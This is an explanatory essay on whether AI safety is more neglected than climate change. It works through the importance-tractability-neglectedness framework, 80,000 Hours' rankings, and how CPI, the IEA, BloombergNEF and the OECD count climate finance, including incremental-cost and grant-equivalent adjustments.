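# Spending on climate change and on AI safety: the argument from neglectedness

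## What does the neglectedness argument say about climate change and AI?

Governments, companies and households put about $2 trillion a year into climate finance, which is money invested or spent to cut greenhouse gas emissions or cope with a changed climate. Philanthropists gave roughly half a billion dollars in 2025 to artificial intelligence (AI) safety, meaning work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and their giving is on course to pass $1.5 billion in 2026. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donors and workers can do the most good, conclude from this gap that an extra dollar or career achieves more in AI safety. They call a problem neglected when it receives few resources, so this is known as the argument from neglectedness.

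Climate money goes mostly on equipment and construction, such as solar and wind farms, batteries, electric vehicles and flood defences. Some of it is public grants, and *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, an article from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives two American examples: $27 billion that the Environmental Protection Agency awarded in 2024 for cutting greenhouse gases, and up to $7 billion for regional hydrogen projects. AI safety money goes mostly on people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended), control (safeguards that limit the damage if alignment fails), interpretability (the study of how the systems work inside) and policy. A solar farm also earns its owner an income, while a research salary earns its funder none, which accounts for much of the difficulty in comparing the two totals.

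### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

What a donor would like to know is the marginal return: the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar already spent. Nobody can look that up. Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky developed a way to approximate it, at the project that became the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to the history in the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. He judged problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has a quantitative version, in which the factors multiply:

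good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

Importance, the first bracket, measures how much better the world would be without the problem. Tractability measures how much extra effort achieves, usually expressed as the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. Neglectedness is one divided by the resources the problem already receives, so an extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field with $100 million and a 0.0001% increase for a field with $1 trillion. When you multiply the brackets, the percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar.

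Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, and that doubling the resources spent on it would solve 10% of it, or about 0.1% for each 1% increase. If the problem receives $1 billion a year, an extra $1 million is a 0.1% increase, which solves 0.01% of the problem and does 0.1 units of good. If it received only $100 million a year, the extra $1 million would be a 1% increase and would do 1 unit of good, ten times as much. But if doubling the smaller budget would solve only 1% of the problem, the extra $1 million would do 0.1 units of good, the same as with the larger budget.

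Problems could plausibly differ in tractability by that much. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that a doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

### The argument and its premises

For climate change and AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Climate change receives far more money than AI safety.
2. Returns diminish: the more money a field already has, the less each further dollar achieves.
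3. The two problems are comparable in size and in tractability, or AI is the larger problem.
4. So the next dollar does more good in AI safety.

All of the premises are empirical, at least in part, but they are not equally secure. Anyone can check the gap in money by counting, once they have settled what to count. (That turns out to matter a lot.)

The case for diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of childhood immunisation. It is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it so vigorously that it is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor. The organisation thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. On that assumption, a field with a hundredth of the money offers a hundred times the marginal return, other things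 equal. The assumption could be false of a particular field. According to the EA Forum entry, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed a framework that replaces neglectedness with a factor they call leverage, so that it also covers problems with constant or increasing returns.

Low spending is a good sign only if others are staying away for bad reasons, a further condition that people who quote the argument tend to omit. If donors avoid a field because it has nothing worth funding, the next dollar will do no better than theirs would have. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI safety is neglected for a bad reason, because the people with most at stake in an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects) are future generations, who can't vote or buy anything.

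Whether AI is the larger problem depends only partly on ethics. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) cites a study by R. Daniel Bressler that projects 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone comes to 80 million expected deaths. On this measure, someone who accepts that 1% estimate and ignores future generations should see the two problems as about equal, even under the hotter projection. At 10%, AI would be ten times larger. Counting future generations makes the difference far greater, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

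The comparison of size depends almost entirely on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at over 5%. That is reason to take the risk seriously, but it is a different sort of evidence from a mortality projection. Deaths are also an incomplete measure of the harm from climate change. Even so, AI is the larger problem on fairly modest estimates of the risk, and the claim about size looks easier to defend than the claim about tractability, for which there is much less evidence.

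The conclusion applies only to the next dollar spent. One can accept it and still think, as 80,000 Hours does, that the world spends too little on climate change.

### How 80,000 Hours applies it

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change from its list of the most pressing problems to a lower category, alongside global health. The first reason it gave was neglectedness. In 2022 it had cited an estimate of $640 billion a year in climate finance, for 2019/20, and by 2024 the latest version of that estimate was $1.265 trillion. It argued that the 100,000th person to work on an issue will probably have less impact than the 100th, all else equal. Its other reasons included that warming above 4°C now looks less likely than it did and that climate change is much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction.

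Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, makes the current version of the case in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, which he adapted from a chapter of his book. He puts philanthropic spending on climate at $6–10 billion a year as of 2024 and says government grants run into the tens of billions in the United States alone. His figure for all climate financing is $1.6 trillion.

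Todd, however, uses none of these figures in his chart comparing problems. The chart in 80,000 Hours' edition puts climate change at $100 billion and AI alignment and control at $1 billion. In a note, he explains that these are orders of magnitude and that he counted only government or grant funding, so he left out the more than $1 trillion of climate finance. He also chose an upper estimate for AI, to be conservative.

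That makes the gap a hundredfold. Against the same $1 billion, the full $1.6 trillion would make it 1,600-fold, and climate philanthropy alone would make it six- to tenfold. These ratios are rough because the $1 billion has no year attached and isn't purely philanthropic. The choice of climate figure matters because, under the scoring system in its framework, 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice when the difference between the two is about a hundredfold, and regards anything much smaller as a close call. If the two problems are equal in size and tractability, the gap in Todd's chart just reaches that threshold, but the gap based on philanthropy alone does not.

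Looser versions of the argument have circulated for years. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had by then given in total to AI risks with about $500 billion a year of climate finance, and called the gap around 10,000-fold. The ratio is actually about 3,600. Neither ratio means very much, because both compare one funder's giving over all its years with everybody's climate finance in a single year.

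One weakness of Todd's comparison is that it sets a broad problem against a narrow one. "Climate change" covers every sector that emits greenhouse gases, while "AI alignment and control" is one part of AI safety. 80,000 Hours gives a general warning that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Comparing all work on AI risk with work on cheaper low-carbon cement, for example, would give a very different ratio, and the cement work might turn out to be more neglected.

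In 80,000 Hours' notes, Todd compares AI risk with global health rather than climate change. AI risk receives under 1% as much money, so if returns are logarithmic and the problems are otherwise alike, extra work on it would be about 100 times more effective. He adjusts this figure up for the larger scale of an existential risk, and down for lower tractability and for regression to the mean, since extreme estimates tend to be extreme partly because of error. His attempt to balance these adjustments brings him back to 100. He also observes that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat less solvable, so one shouldn't multiply the factors as if they varied independently.

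The argument is also weaker for careers than for donations. MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said in reply to a question in *Anon asks* that the standard advice is probably about right for funding: people who prioritise the long-term future should fund AI, biosecurity or similar work. He thought neglectedness works very differently for labour. A dollar can be spent in either field, but an experienced grid engineer may be very useful in one and not much use in the other. Todd advises taking an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on a top problem.

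### Is neglectedness a weak guide?

An early objection came from John Halstead, a climate researcher within effective altruism. *Climate change questions for Johannes Ackva and John Halstead* (Freeman, 2021) collected forum readers' questions for the two researchers. One reader understood Halstead to disagree with people who say that climate change isn't neglected, and asked him why.

Halstead replied that he agreed climate change is not neglected, but he thought this "a bit of a weak steer" in deciding whether to work on it, because many other things also determine how much good the work does. He wrote that AI safety was more neglected, "but I have almost no idea how to make progress on this problem", whereas climate change offered quite a clear path. He added that some climate solutions, such as nuclear power and carbon capture, are neglected. For high-stakes decisions, he wanted people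 to work out directly which cause is more cost-effective.

His point about neglected solutions matters because donors can choose which climate work to fund. In the same thread, Ackva argued that the best climate charities outperform more easily understood ones by much more than tenfold, partly because of neglectedness, advocacy and innovation. If he is right, we can infer little from the $1.6 trillion in climate finance about the return on a grant to a small group that lobbies for advanced nuclear research.

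The forum user Arepo shared Halstead's unease and had argued in *Against neglectedness* (2017) that 80,000 Hours gave the factor too much weight, with little justification.

The natural reply is that the framework already includes tractability as a separate factor, so someone who shares Halstead's view of AI safety can give it a low tractability score. If the two problems are equal in size and AI safety has a hundredfold advantage in neglectedness, climate change scores higher only if AI safety is more than a hundred times less tractable. Having "almost no idea how to make progress" doesn't require a tractability score near zero. 80,000 Hours scores by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a sure way to solve a tenth of it, and a field whose projects are each unlikely to succeed can still score reasonably well.

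This works as a defence of the framework, but not of people who go straight from the spending gap to the conclusion, since they assume equal tractability without saying so. The middle bracket, solvability, is also hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest factor to score, and relies on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts, where a problem needs new techniques. Todd grants that it is much harder to know whether one is making progress on AI risk than on global health or pandemics, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do. However, Halstead was writing in 2021, and Todd can now point to many concrete research projects that he says seem likely to help "at least a bit".

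Halstead prefers a direct estimate, but that also depends on a guess about tractability. Todd sketches one in 80,000 Hours' notes. If 10,000 determined people could together lower the risk from AI by one percentage point, that would be worth at least 80 million lives, or 8,000 for each of them. He puts this at perhaps 20 times what a person could save over a career by earning money and donating it to global health. The arithmetic is correct, but the one percentage point is a figure Todd finds plausible, and nobody has measured it.

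## How much money goes to climate change, and why do the totals differ?

The hundredfold gap in Todd's chart becomes a 1,600-fold gap if one replaces his climate figure with all climate finance. But governments have never agreed on a definition of climate finance, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a tracker of international climate funds, so everyone who adds it up has to decide what to count.

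The figure of about $2 trillion a year comes from Climate Policy Initiative (CPI), a research and advisory organisation. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and BloombergNEF, a commercial research firm, reach similar totals but count different things. The total governments argue about is much smaller and covers only money that developed countries provide or mobilise for developing ones.

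### How CPI builds its total

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) describes CPI's method, which starts by defining what counts as climate finance. CPI counts investment that directly or indirectly cuts emissions or helps people cope with a changed climate, as well as spending on the policy support and training that make such investment possible. It leaves out nuclear power and fossil fuels. It includes power lines only if they connect exclusively to renewable generation, because it is hard to tell whether an ordinary grid upgrade helps renewables.

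Next, CPI collects data from over 30 sources, including surveys of development banks, green bond documents, BloombergNEF's data on renewable energy projects and the IEA's estimates of spending on energy efficiency. For small solar installations and batteries, it relies partly on assumptions about what each one costs. It then makes the datasets consistent and removes overlaps. For instance, it adjusts its figures for hydrogen plants to avoid double-counting the renewable power that feeds them.

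CPI counts each project at its full cost. If a developer builds a $100 million solar farm with a $70 million bank loan and $30 million of its own money, CPI records $70 million of debt and $30 million of equity. It counts the full $100 million even if a gas plant with the same output would have cost $80 million.

CPI counts only primary transactions, meaning those that put new money into a project. If the developer later sells the solar farm to a pension fund, CPI ignores the sale because it adds no new panels. CPI also ignores guarantees and insurance. A development bank that guarantees the $70 million loan may have made the project possible, but it will probably never pay anything out.

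By this method, climate finance came to $2.008 trillion in 2024. Mitigation received $1.907 trillion and adaptation $64 billion, or about 3%. The remaining $36 billion went to projects that do both, such as restoring mangroves, which store carbon and protect the coast from floods. CPI split some of these projects into their mitigation and adaptation parts for the first time in 2024, which accounts for $5.4 billion of the adaptation figure. Adaptation alone would therefore look about 30 times more neglected than climate change as a whole.

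The 2026 edition, published in June 2026, has full figures only through 2024. For 2025, CPI gives a preliminary estimate of $2.06 trillion. Only five of its 22 datasets had complete figures for that year, and those five had accounted for 22% of climate finance between 2019 and 2024. For most of the others, CPI looked for published growth rates or totals and adjusted them where the source had historically differed from its own count. It filled the remaining gaps by projecting older values forward or by assuming that 2025 was the same as 2024. The 2025 figure is therefore largely an extrapolation, and a later revision could easily erase the $50 billion increase.

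Growth in climate finance has slowed. CPI's total rose by 30% in 2021, 22% in 2022, 16% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, and by an estimated 2.5% in 2025. In its press release, Climate Policy Initiative (2026) suggests that maturing markets and cheaper technology may explain part of the slowdown, since a fall in the price of solar panels lowers the dollar total even if people install just as many. It still considers the pace far too slow, because it estimates that at least $6.2 trillion a year will be needed by 2035. Because of the slowdown, recent changes in the ratio of climate spending to AI safety spending come almost entirely from AI safety, where philanthropic giving is on course to triple between 2025 and 2026.

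#### Revisions and missing money

CPI revises its past totals as it finds more data, and its earlier estimates can make growth look faster than it was. The near-doubling that 80,000 Hours cited, from $640 billion a year to $1.265 trillion, came from CPI's earlier estimates for 2019/20 and 2021/22. In the 2026 edition, Abraham and colleagues estimate that spending in the same two periods averaged about $1.01 trillion and $1.48 trillion a year, a rise of 46%. A good part of the apparent increase was existing spending that CPI had not yet counted. The revision does not make climate change look more neglected, since it means the field was already better funded in 2020 than 80,000 Hours had thought.

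CPI's total still misses some money because its data are patchy on what governments spend within their own countries, on investment between developing countries, and on private spending on adaptation or outside the energy sector. CPI provisionally estimates that a few of these gaps in 2024 included $121 billion for power grids that support renewables, $102 billion for metro systems and $17–25 billion for things households buy to protect themselves, such as surface drains. Including them would raise the total to about $2.25 trillion. The metro figure would probably shrink once CPI works out what share of a metro's cost should count as climate finance.

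### Why the IEA and BloombergNEF get different figures

The IEA expects around $2.2 trillion to be invested in clean energy in 2026, according to its *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026). That covers renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emission fuels, efficiency and electrification, but not adaptation, farming or forestry. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) gives growth of 4–7% from 2025, depending on the region, which implies a 2025 total of about $2.1 trillion.

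The IEA also differs from CPI in timing, because CPI counts commitments and the IEA counts capital spending. According to IEA's *Tracking energy investment* (2026), the agency spreads a power plant's cost evenly from the year of the final investment decision to the year the plant starts operating. If a company commits $900 million in 2024 to a wind farm that opens in 2026, the IEA records $300 million in each of the three years. When an industry is growing, commitments run ahead of spending, so CPI's figure for renewables should be higher than the IEA's, which it is.

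The other big difference is in how they count equipment that replaces something conventional. The IEA counts only the incremental cost, which is how much more the clean option costs than the one it replaces. If an electric car costs $40,000 and a comparable petrol car costs $34,000, CPI counts $40,000 and the IEA counts $6,000. The IEA's approach is closer to what most people would mean by spending on climate change, because the buyer needed a car anyway. But it relies more on judgment, because someone has to choose the comparable car, and the IEA describes its efficiency estimate as "not definitive". When a clean option costs less than the conventional one, the IEA doesn't subtract the saving from its total.

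Abraham and colleagues compare the two organisations' figures for 2024 line by line. The table below groups their smaller categories together.

| 2024, billions of dollars | CPI | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power and low-emission fuels | 899 | 780 |
| Nuclear and other clean power | not counted | 72 |
| Energy storage | 51 | 57 |
| Electricity grids | 1 | 388 |
| Efficiency and other end uses in buildings and industry | 386 | 418 |
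| Transport | 492 | 312 |
| Adaptation, land use, waste and other | 176 | not counted |
| **Total without fossil fuels** | **2,008** | **2,031** |

(The rows don't quite add up to the totals, because of rounding.)

The totals differ by only about 1%, largely by coincidence. CPI's figures are about $475 billion higher across renewables, transport and the last row, while the IEA's are about $500 billion higher across the other rows, mainly because of grids. The close match is therefore weak evidence that either total is right, especially since CPI takes some of its efficiency data from the IEA.

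BloombergNEF (2026) reports a higher total: $2.3 trillion of investment in the energy transition in 2025, up 8% from 2024. Electric vehicles and chargers received $893 billion, renewable energy $690 billion and grids $483 billion, with small sums for nuclear power ($36 billion) and hydrogen ($7.3 billion). Growth in BloombergNEF's total has slowed from 27% in 2021, and CPI also finds a slowdown.

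Transport explains much of the difference between BloombergNEF's total and the others. BloombergNEF's figure for electric vehicles and chargers grew by 21% in 2025, which implies about $740 billion for 2024. CPI's transport figure for 2024 is only $492 billion, even though it also includes rail and public transport. The two organisations presumably differ over which vehicles to include or how to price them.

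BloombergNEF also reports $127 billion of investment in factories and battery metals in 2025, and $1.2 trillion of debt that companies and governments issued for the energy transition. It keeps both figures separate from the $2.3 trillion. Companies borrow to build wind farms and grids, so adding the debt to the investment would count much of the same money twice.

### The United Nations assessment

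The Standing Committee on Finance of the UN climate convention (the UNFCCC) publishes its own assessment every two years. The seventh came out on 27 October 2026. Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026) reports that the committee found global climate finance averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, up 32%.

The committee's total is probably not an independent fourth estimate. UNFCCC's *Biennial Assessment and Overview of Climate Finance Flows* says that governments asked the committee to draw on "the available sources of information". CPI also aligns its definition with the committee's. CPI's figures average $1.95 trillion for 2023 and 2024, 32% above its average for the previous two years. The committee's total is therefore best taken as an endorsement of this way of counting.

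The latest headline figures are as follows.

| Source | What it counts | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI, from Abraham and colleagues | Commitments to mitigation and adaptation, at full project cost | 2024 | $2.01 trillion |
| CPI, from Abraham and colleagues | The same | 2025, preliminary | $2.06 trillion |
| IEA | Capital spending on clean energy, with efficiency and electrification at incremental cost | 2026, expected | $2.2 trillion |
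| BloombergNEF | Spending to deploy clean energy technology, including electric vehicles and grids | 2025 | $2.3 trillion |
| UNFCCC committee, from Climate Solutions News | Mitigation and adaptation, from existing sources | 2023–24 average | $1.9 trillion |

### Money from developed to developing countries

According to Abraham and colleagues, 85% of climate finance stayed in its country of origin in 2024. But in climate negotiations, "climate finance" often means only the money that developed countries provide or raise for developing ones. Developed countries promised in 2009 to bring this amount to $100 billion a year by 2020, and later extended the goal to 2025.

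The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has kept the best-known tally since 2015, at the request of the donors. It counts public money and the private investment mobilised by that money. If a development bank lends $50 million to a wind farm and this persuades commercial banks to lend another $30 million, the tally could include both sums.

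By this count, developed countries missed the goal in 2020 and 2021, met it in 2022, and reached $132.8 billion in 2023 and a record $136.7 billion in 2024. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), by the American environmental group NRDC, notes that the public part fell from $109.9 billion in 2023 to $106.2 billion in 2024, the first fall since the tally began. The total rose only because the rest, mostly mobilised private investment, grew from about $23 billion to about $30 billion.

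The OECD won't have figures for 2025 before 2027, so it's harder to say what has happened since. Foreign aid for all purposes fell by 23% in 2025, the steepest drop on record. But the multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, raised their climate finance for low- and middle-income countries by 21% that year, to $103 billion. In *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, Gabbatiss (2026) found that pledges of public money to developing countries had dropped by more than 70% in 2026. Pledges are promises, often covering several years, so spending won't necessarily fall by as much.

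#### Should a loan count in full?

The main dispute is about loans. The OECD's tally includes a loan at face value, so $100 million lent counts the same as $100 million given away. Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups on debt, argues in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that the OECD's report emphasises mobilising private finance and avoids harder questions about developed countries' money, including whether there is enough of it and how generous the terms are. Eurodad also objects to the OECD's use of its own list of aid recipients to decide which countries are "developing".

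The alternative is to count only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, its grant equivalent:

grant equivalent = amount lent − present value of the repayments

The present value of a future payment is what it is worth today. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents, because 61 cents invested today would grow to a dollar by then.

Suppose a government lends $100 million for a solar farm at 2% interest. The borrower pays $2 million a year for ten years and then returns the $100 million. If the borrower would otherwise have paid 5%, the calculation goes like this:

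- The ten interest payments are worth $15.4 million today.
- The final repayment is worth $61.4 million today.
- Together they are worth $76.8 million, so the grant equivalent is $23.2 million.

At face value, the lender gets credit for $100 million, over four times the grant equivalent. If the loan were at the full market rate of 5%, its grant equivalent would be zero, but it would still count as $100 million at face value.

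The grant equivalent depends on the interest rate one assumes. If the borrower is a poor country that would have had to pay 9% elsewhere, the same loan has a grant equivalent of $45 million. Grant-equivalent accounting therefore gives a better number than the crude one it replaces, but one that is harder to check because it depends on a judgement about the rate at which a country could have borrowed.

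The OECD reported about $116 billion in climate finance for developing countries in 2022, but Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, put the true value at $28–35 billion. Oxfam counted loans at their grant equivalent, left out mobilised private money, and included only part of the funding for projects that also had other aims. The last adjustment is the most subjective, because someone has to decide how much of an irrigation project's funding, for example, should count as climate spending.

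The OECD and Oxfam are measuring different things. The OECD's figure is a fair guide to how much money developed countries have helped to raise for projects, since loans can pay for a solar farm as well as grants can. Oxfam's figure is a better guide to how much donors have given up. Donors originally promised to "mobilise" $100 billion, which favours the OECD's reading of whether they kept their promise. But countries that must repay loans with interest have good reason to feel that they have received less than $100 billion's worth of help.

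### Does any version change the order of magnitude?

The differences among the global totals are too small to matter to the neglectedness argument or to any sensible decision about where to donate. The 2025 totals from CPI, the IEA and BloombergNEF are within about 12% of each other. Philanthropic funding for AI safety was roughly half a billion dollars that year, so climate spending was about 4,100 times as large by CPI's preliminary figure and about 4,600 times as large by BloombergNEF's.

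Choosing between definitions row by row makes more difference, but not much more. Taking the lower figure in every row of the comparison between CPI and the IEA, and zero where one of them counts nothing, gives a total of about $1.5 trillion for 2024. Taking the higher figure in every row gives about $2.5 trillion. If returns are logarithmic, this range changes the estimated advantage of AI safety by a factor of about 1.6, much less than the uncertainty about tractability.

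Oxfam's way of counting has a much larger effect when applied to the whole world. Of CPI's $2.008 trillion in 2024, only $134 billion was grants. Another $51 billion was concessional public loans, which are made on deliberately generous terms and must have a grant equivalent below their face value. Almost everything else was equity or loans on commercial or near-commercial terms, from people who expect their money back. The gift element of global climate finance was therefore probably between $134 billion and $185 billion. It may have been slightly more, since Abraham and colleagues note that even "non-concessional" public loans are often cheaper than the borrower could get alone.

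The $134 billion of climate grants in 2024 is less than a tenth of the headline total and not far from the $100 billion that Todd used in his chart. It is arguably the fairer figure to compare with AI safety philanthropy, which also consists of grants. It is roughly 270 times AI safety philanthropy in 2025. That ratio is about three times the hundredfold difference at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident, so a modest disagreement about tractability could bring it below the threshold.

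## Should profitable clean-energy investment count as climate spending?

Most of the people who provided the $2 trillion expected something in return, whether a profit, a car or a heating system. Anyone who takes the total as a sign that climate change is already well funded has to decide first whether to count money that people would have been happy to spend anyway.

### Who spends the money, and on what terms

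CPI records who provides each dollar of climate finance. Abraham and colleagues give this breakdown for 2024.

| Source | Billions of dollars, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Commercial financial institutions, mostly banks | 572 |
| Households | 333 |
| Corporations | 327 |
| State-owned financial institutions | 172 |
| State-owned enterprises | 157 |
| Governments | 140 |
| National development banks | 126 |
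| Multilateral development banks | 120 |
| Development banks owned by one country that lend abroad | 34 |
| Multilateral climate funds | 3 |
| Other, public and private | 24 |
| **Total** | **2,008** |

Private sources provided about 62% of the total. Households spent $111 billion on battery electric cars and $87 billion on small solar systems, and they spent most of the rest on making homes more efficient. Abraham and colleagues call the investment by banks and corporations "profit-driven" and say it accounts for about three quarters of the growth in private climate finance since 2019. Some of this investment serves the AI industry. Big technology companies, which need electricity for their data centres, signed 43% of corporate contracts to buy clean power in 2024.

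Public money isn't necessarily given away either. State-owned enterprises and financial institutions often act commercially, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), and 72% of their climate finance came from China. Around 80% of public spending on clean energy in 2024 went to wind and solar power, which private investors are often willing to fund.

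The terms of the money are more informative than its source.

| Instrument | Billions of dollars, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Companies' and households' own money | 729 |
| Commercial loans to projects | 387 |
| Loans to companies and households | 321 |
| Public loans on ordinary terms | 296 |
| Grants | 134 |
| Shares in projects | 84 |
| Concessional public loans | 51 |
| Unknown | 6 |

Only the grants and the concessional loans clearly involve somebody giving something up.

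### Three tests and an electric car

CPI's full-cost approach and the IEA's incremental-cost approach are two ways to decide what to count. A third is additionality, which counts only spending on things that would not have happened if nobody had been trying to address climate change.

A $40,000 electric car bought instead of a $34,000 petrol car counts as $40,000 of climate spending at full cost and $6,000 at incremental cost. If the driver wanted the electric car anyway, perhaps because it accelerates faster, it counts as zero under the additionality test.

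The $6,000 may overstate the electric car's incremental cost because it leaves out running costs. The IEA notes that electric cars generally cost less to run than petrol cars, and that the recent rise in oil prices has increased the saving. If the driver saves $900 a year for ten years, the savings are worth about $6,950 today at a 5% interest rate. The electric car is then about $950 cheaper than the petrol car over its life, so its incremental cost is negative.

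Now suppose the government offers a $5,000 tax credit and 100 people buy the car, 60 of whom would have bought it without the credit. The three tests give very different totals.

| Test | Climate spending on the 100 cars |
|---|---|
| Full cost | $4,000,000 |
| Incremental cost, ignoring running costs | $600,000 |
| Additionality, counting the premium on the 40 extra cars | $240,000 |

The government has given up $500,000 in tax, which matches none of these figures. That comes to $12,500 for each extra electric car, because most of the credits went to people who would have bought one anyway.

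CPI's actual method for electric cars is close to the full-cost test. CPI multiplies the number of cars sold by typical prices and adjusts for government incentives. Climate Policy Initiative's *The Methodology behind the Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) explains that CPI can't track every sale, so it uses market research to estimate how much of the money came from loans and how many of the buyers were companies.

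Metayer, Arvis and Postic (2025), in *From headline trillions to actual millions*, examined the estimates of future climate investment needs that are most influential in United Nations negotiations. They found that these estimates include the full cost of power plants but only the battery cost of electric cars.

### How much of the total passes each test?

CPI's $2.008 trillion total for 2024 mixes two of the tests. It is mostly a full-cost figure, but for energy efficiency in buildings and industry, CPI starts from the IEA's estimates, which include the full cost of refurbishments that save energy but only the extra cost of efficient new equipment.

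Nobody seems to publish a total that uses incremental cost throughout, but two changes to CPI's total give a rough one. The first replaces CPI's $492 billion for transport with the IEA's incremental figure of $312 billion. The second replaces CPI's $899 billion for renewable power and low-emission fuels with zero, since most new large renewable plants now produce electricity more cheaply than new fossil fuel plants would. Large solar farms, for example, were 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative in 2024. The resulting total is about $930 billion.

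This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some renewable projects still cost more than the fossil alternative, so zero is too low for them. The IEA's transport figure also includes items that CPI leaves out, such as plug-in hybrids. And the zero depends on comparing costs over a plant's whole life. A solar farm's owner pays for almost everything at the start, while a gas plant's owner keeps buying fuel for decades, so solar could still have a positive incremental cost if only upfront spending is counted.

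Metayer and colleagues say that anyone calculating incremental costs must decide what would have happened otherwise, how many years to look ahead, and whether to subtract investment no longer needed in other sectors. They think the choice between total and incremental cost can change estimates of future needs by orders of magnitude. In the rough calculation above, it changes the estimate of current spending by a factor of only about two, partly because so much of CPI's efficiency figure was already incremental.

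#### What would have happened anyway?

Additionality is much harder to estimate. Climate Policy Initiative would like to separate the private investment that public money mobilises from investment that companies make on their own, but says the data are not good enough. Governments have disagreed since 2009 over what counts as "new and additional" climate finance.

Recent policy changes provide some evidence. Global sales of electric cars fell by 8% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, after policy changes in China and the United States, according to pv magazine Australia's *Nearly 30% of cars sold in 2026 to be electric* (2026). Sales rose in that quarter by nearly 30% in Europe and by 75% in Latin America, so they presumably fell by well over 8% where policy changed. Global investment in renewable energy also fell, by 9.5% in 2025. Abraham and colleagues attribute most of this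 to China, where investors were unsure how new pricing rules would affect them.

Both episodes suggest that a good deal of "profitable" investment is profitable only because of government policy, though sales would have changed somewhat anyway. They don't show how much investment would survive if governments dropped all their climate policies.

Governments can also promote clean energy for reasons other than concern about the climate. In 2024 Ethiopia moved to halt imports of petrol and diesel cars. This probably led many people to buy electric cars who otherwise wouldn't have, but the government acted mainly because fuel imports were expensive and the country had plentiful renewable electricity. In Pakistan, small solar systems made up 86% of climate finance in 2024. People in developing countries often buy these systems because grid electricity is expensive and unreliable, and would presumably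 do so even if carbon dioxide were harmless.

Metayer and colleagues recommend sorting spending by intent. They would separate electric buses, which are mainly for cleaner air and less traffic, from early coal plant closures, which are motivated by climate change. This label would be useful, but intent is a poor guide to additionality, because a government that intends to cut emissions can still subsidize people who would have bought an electric car anyway.

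### A narrow measure

A simple alternative is to count only grants and concessional loans, which came to $185 billion in 2024, about 9% of CPI's total.

Two projects that Climate Policy Initiative uses to explain its categories illustrate the difficulty, though they don't show how much climate spending is additional. In one, a company put $87 million of its own money into a solar plant in India, with a long-term contract to sell the power to the national energy corporation. In the other, the Export-Import Bank of Korea lent $60 million on concessional terms for sewers in a Cambodian town, to reduce pollution and improve hygiene. The narrow measure counts all of the money for the sewers and none of the money for the solar plant, though the solar plant very likely did more to cut emissions.

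The biggest omission is policy that makes private investment profitable. A carbon price or a building standard can cause billions of dollars of investment without appearing as a grant. Subsidies can also be left out. Suppose a company builds a $100 million solar farm because the government guarantees it a high price for its electricity, which brings in $30 million more than the market price would. CPI counts the $100 million but not the $30 million, since the guaranteed price repays an investment it has already counted. This makes sense for adding up investment, but the narrow measure excludes the $100 million because it is private money, so it counts nothing for a project that cost the public $30 million.

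Tax credits cause a similar problem. In the United States, a bank may invest in a wind farm in return for the tax credits the farm earns. CPI counts the bank's contribution as part of the project's capital. Taxpayers bear much of the cost, but their share doesn't appear as a grant. American households could also claim 30% of the cost of some home improvements against their taxes, up to $2,000 a year for a heat pump.

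The narrow measure also overstates some spending, because it counts concessional loans at their full face value. The OECD requires loans that count as foreign aid to have a gift element of at least 25%. If all $51 billion of concessional loans were at that minimum, counting only their gift element would reduce the narrow measure to about $147 billion. Climate Policy Initiative also assumes that governments pay for all public car chargers through grants, which can't be right everywhere.

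$185 billion is probably too low as a measure of what the world sacrifices for the climate, because guaranteed prices and tax credits are large and the corrections that would lower the figure are fairly small. It also leaves out the costs that regulations impose on companies and their customers, who may have to pay more for a cleaner product.

### Is market investment evidence about neglect?

One view is that profitable investment is ordinary market activity, so it isn't evidence about whether climate change is neglected. A bank that lends to a solar farm at the market rate would do the same for a shopping centre. Similarly, the world's spending on groceries is not a reason to think famine relief is overfunded, even though groceries prevent far more hunger than charities do.

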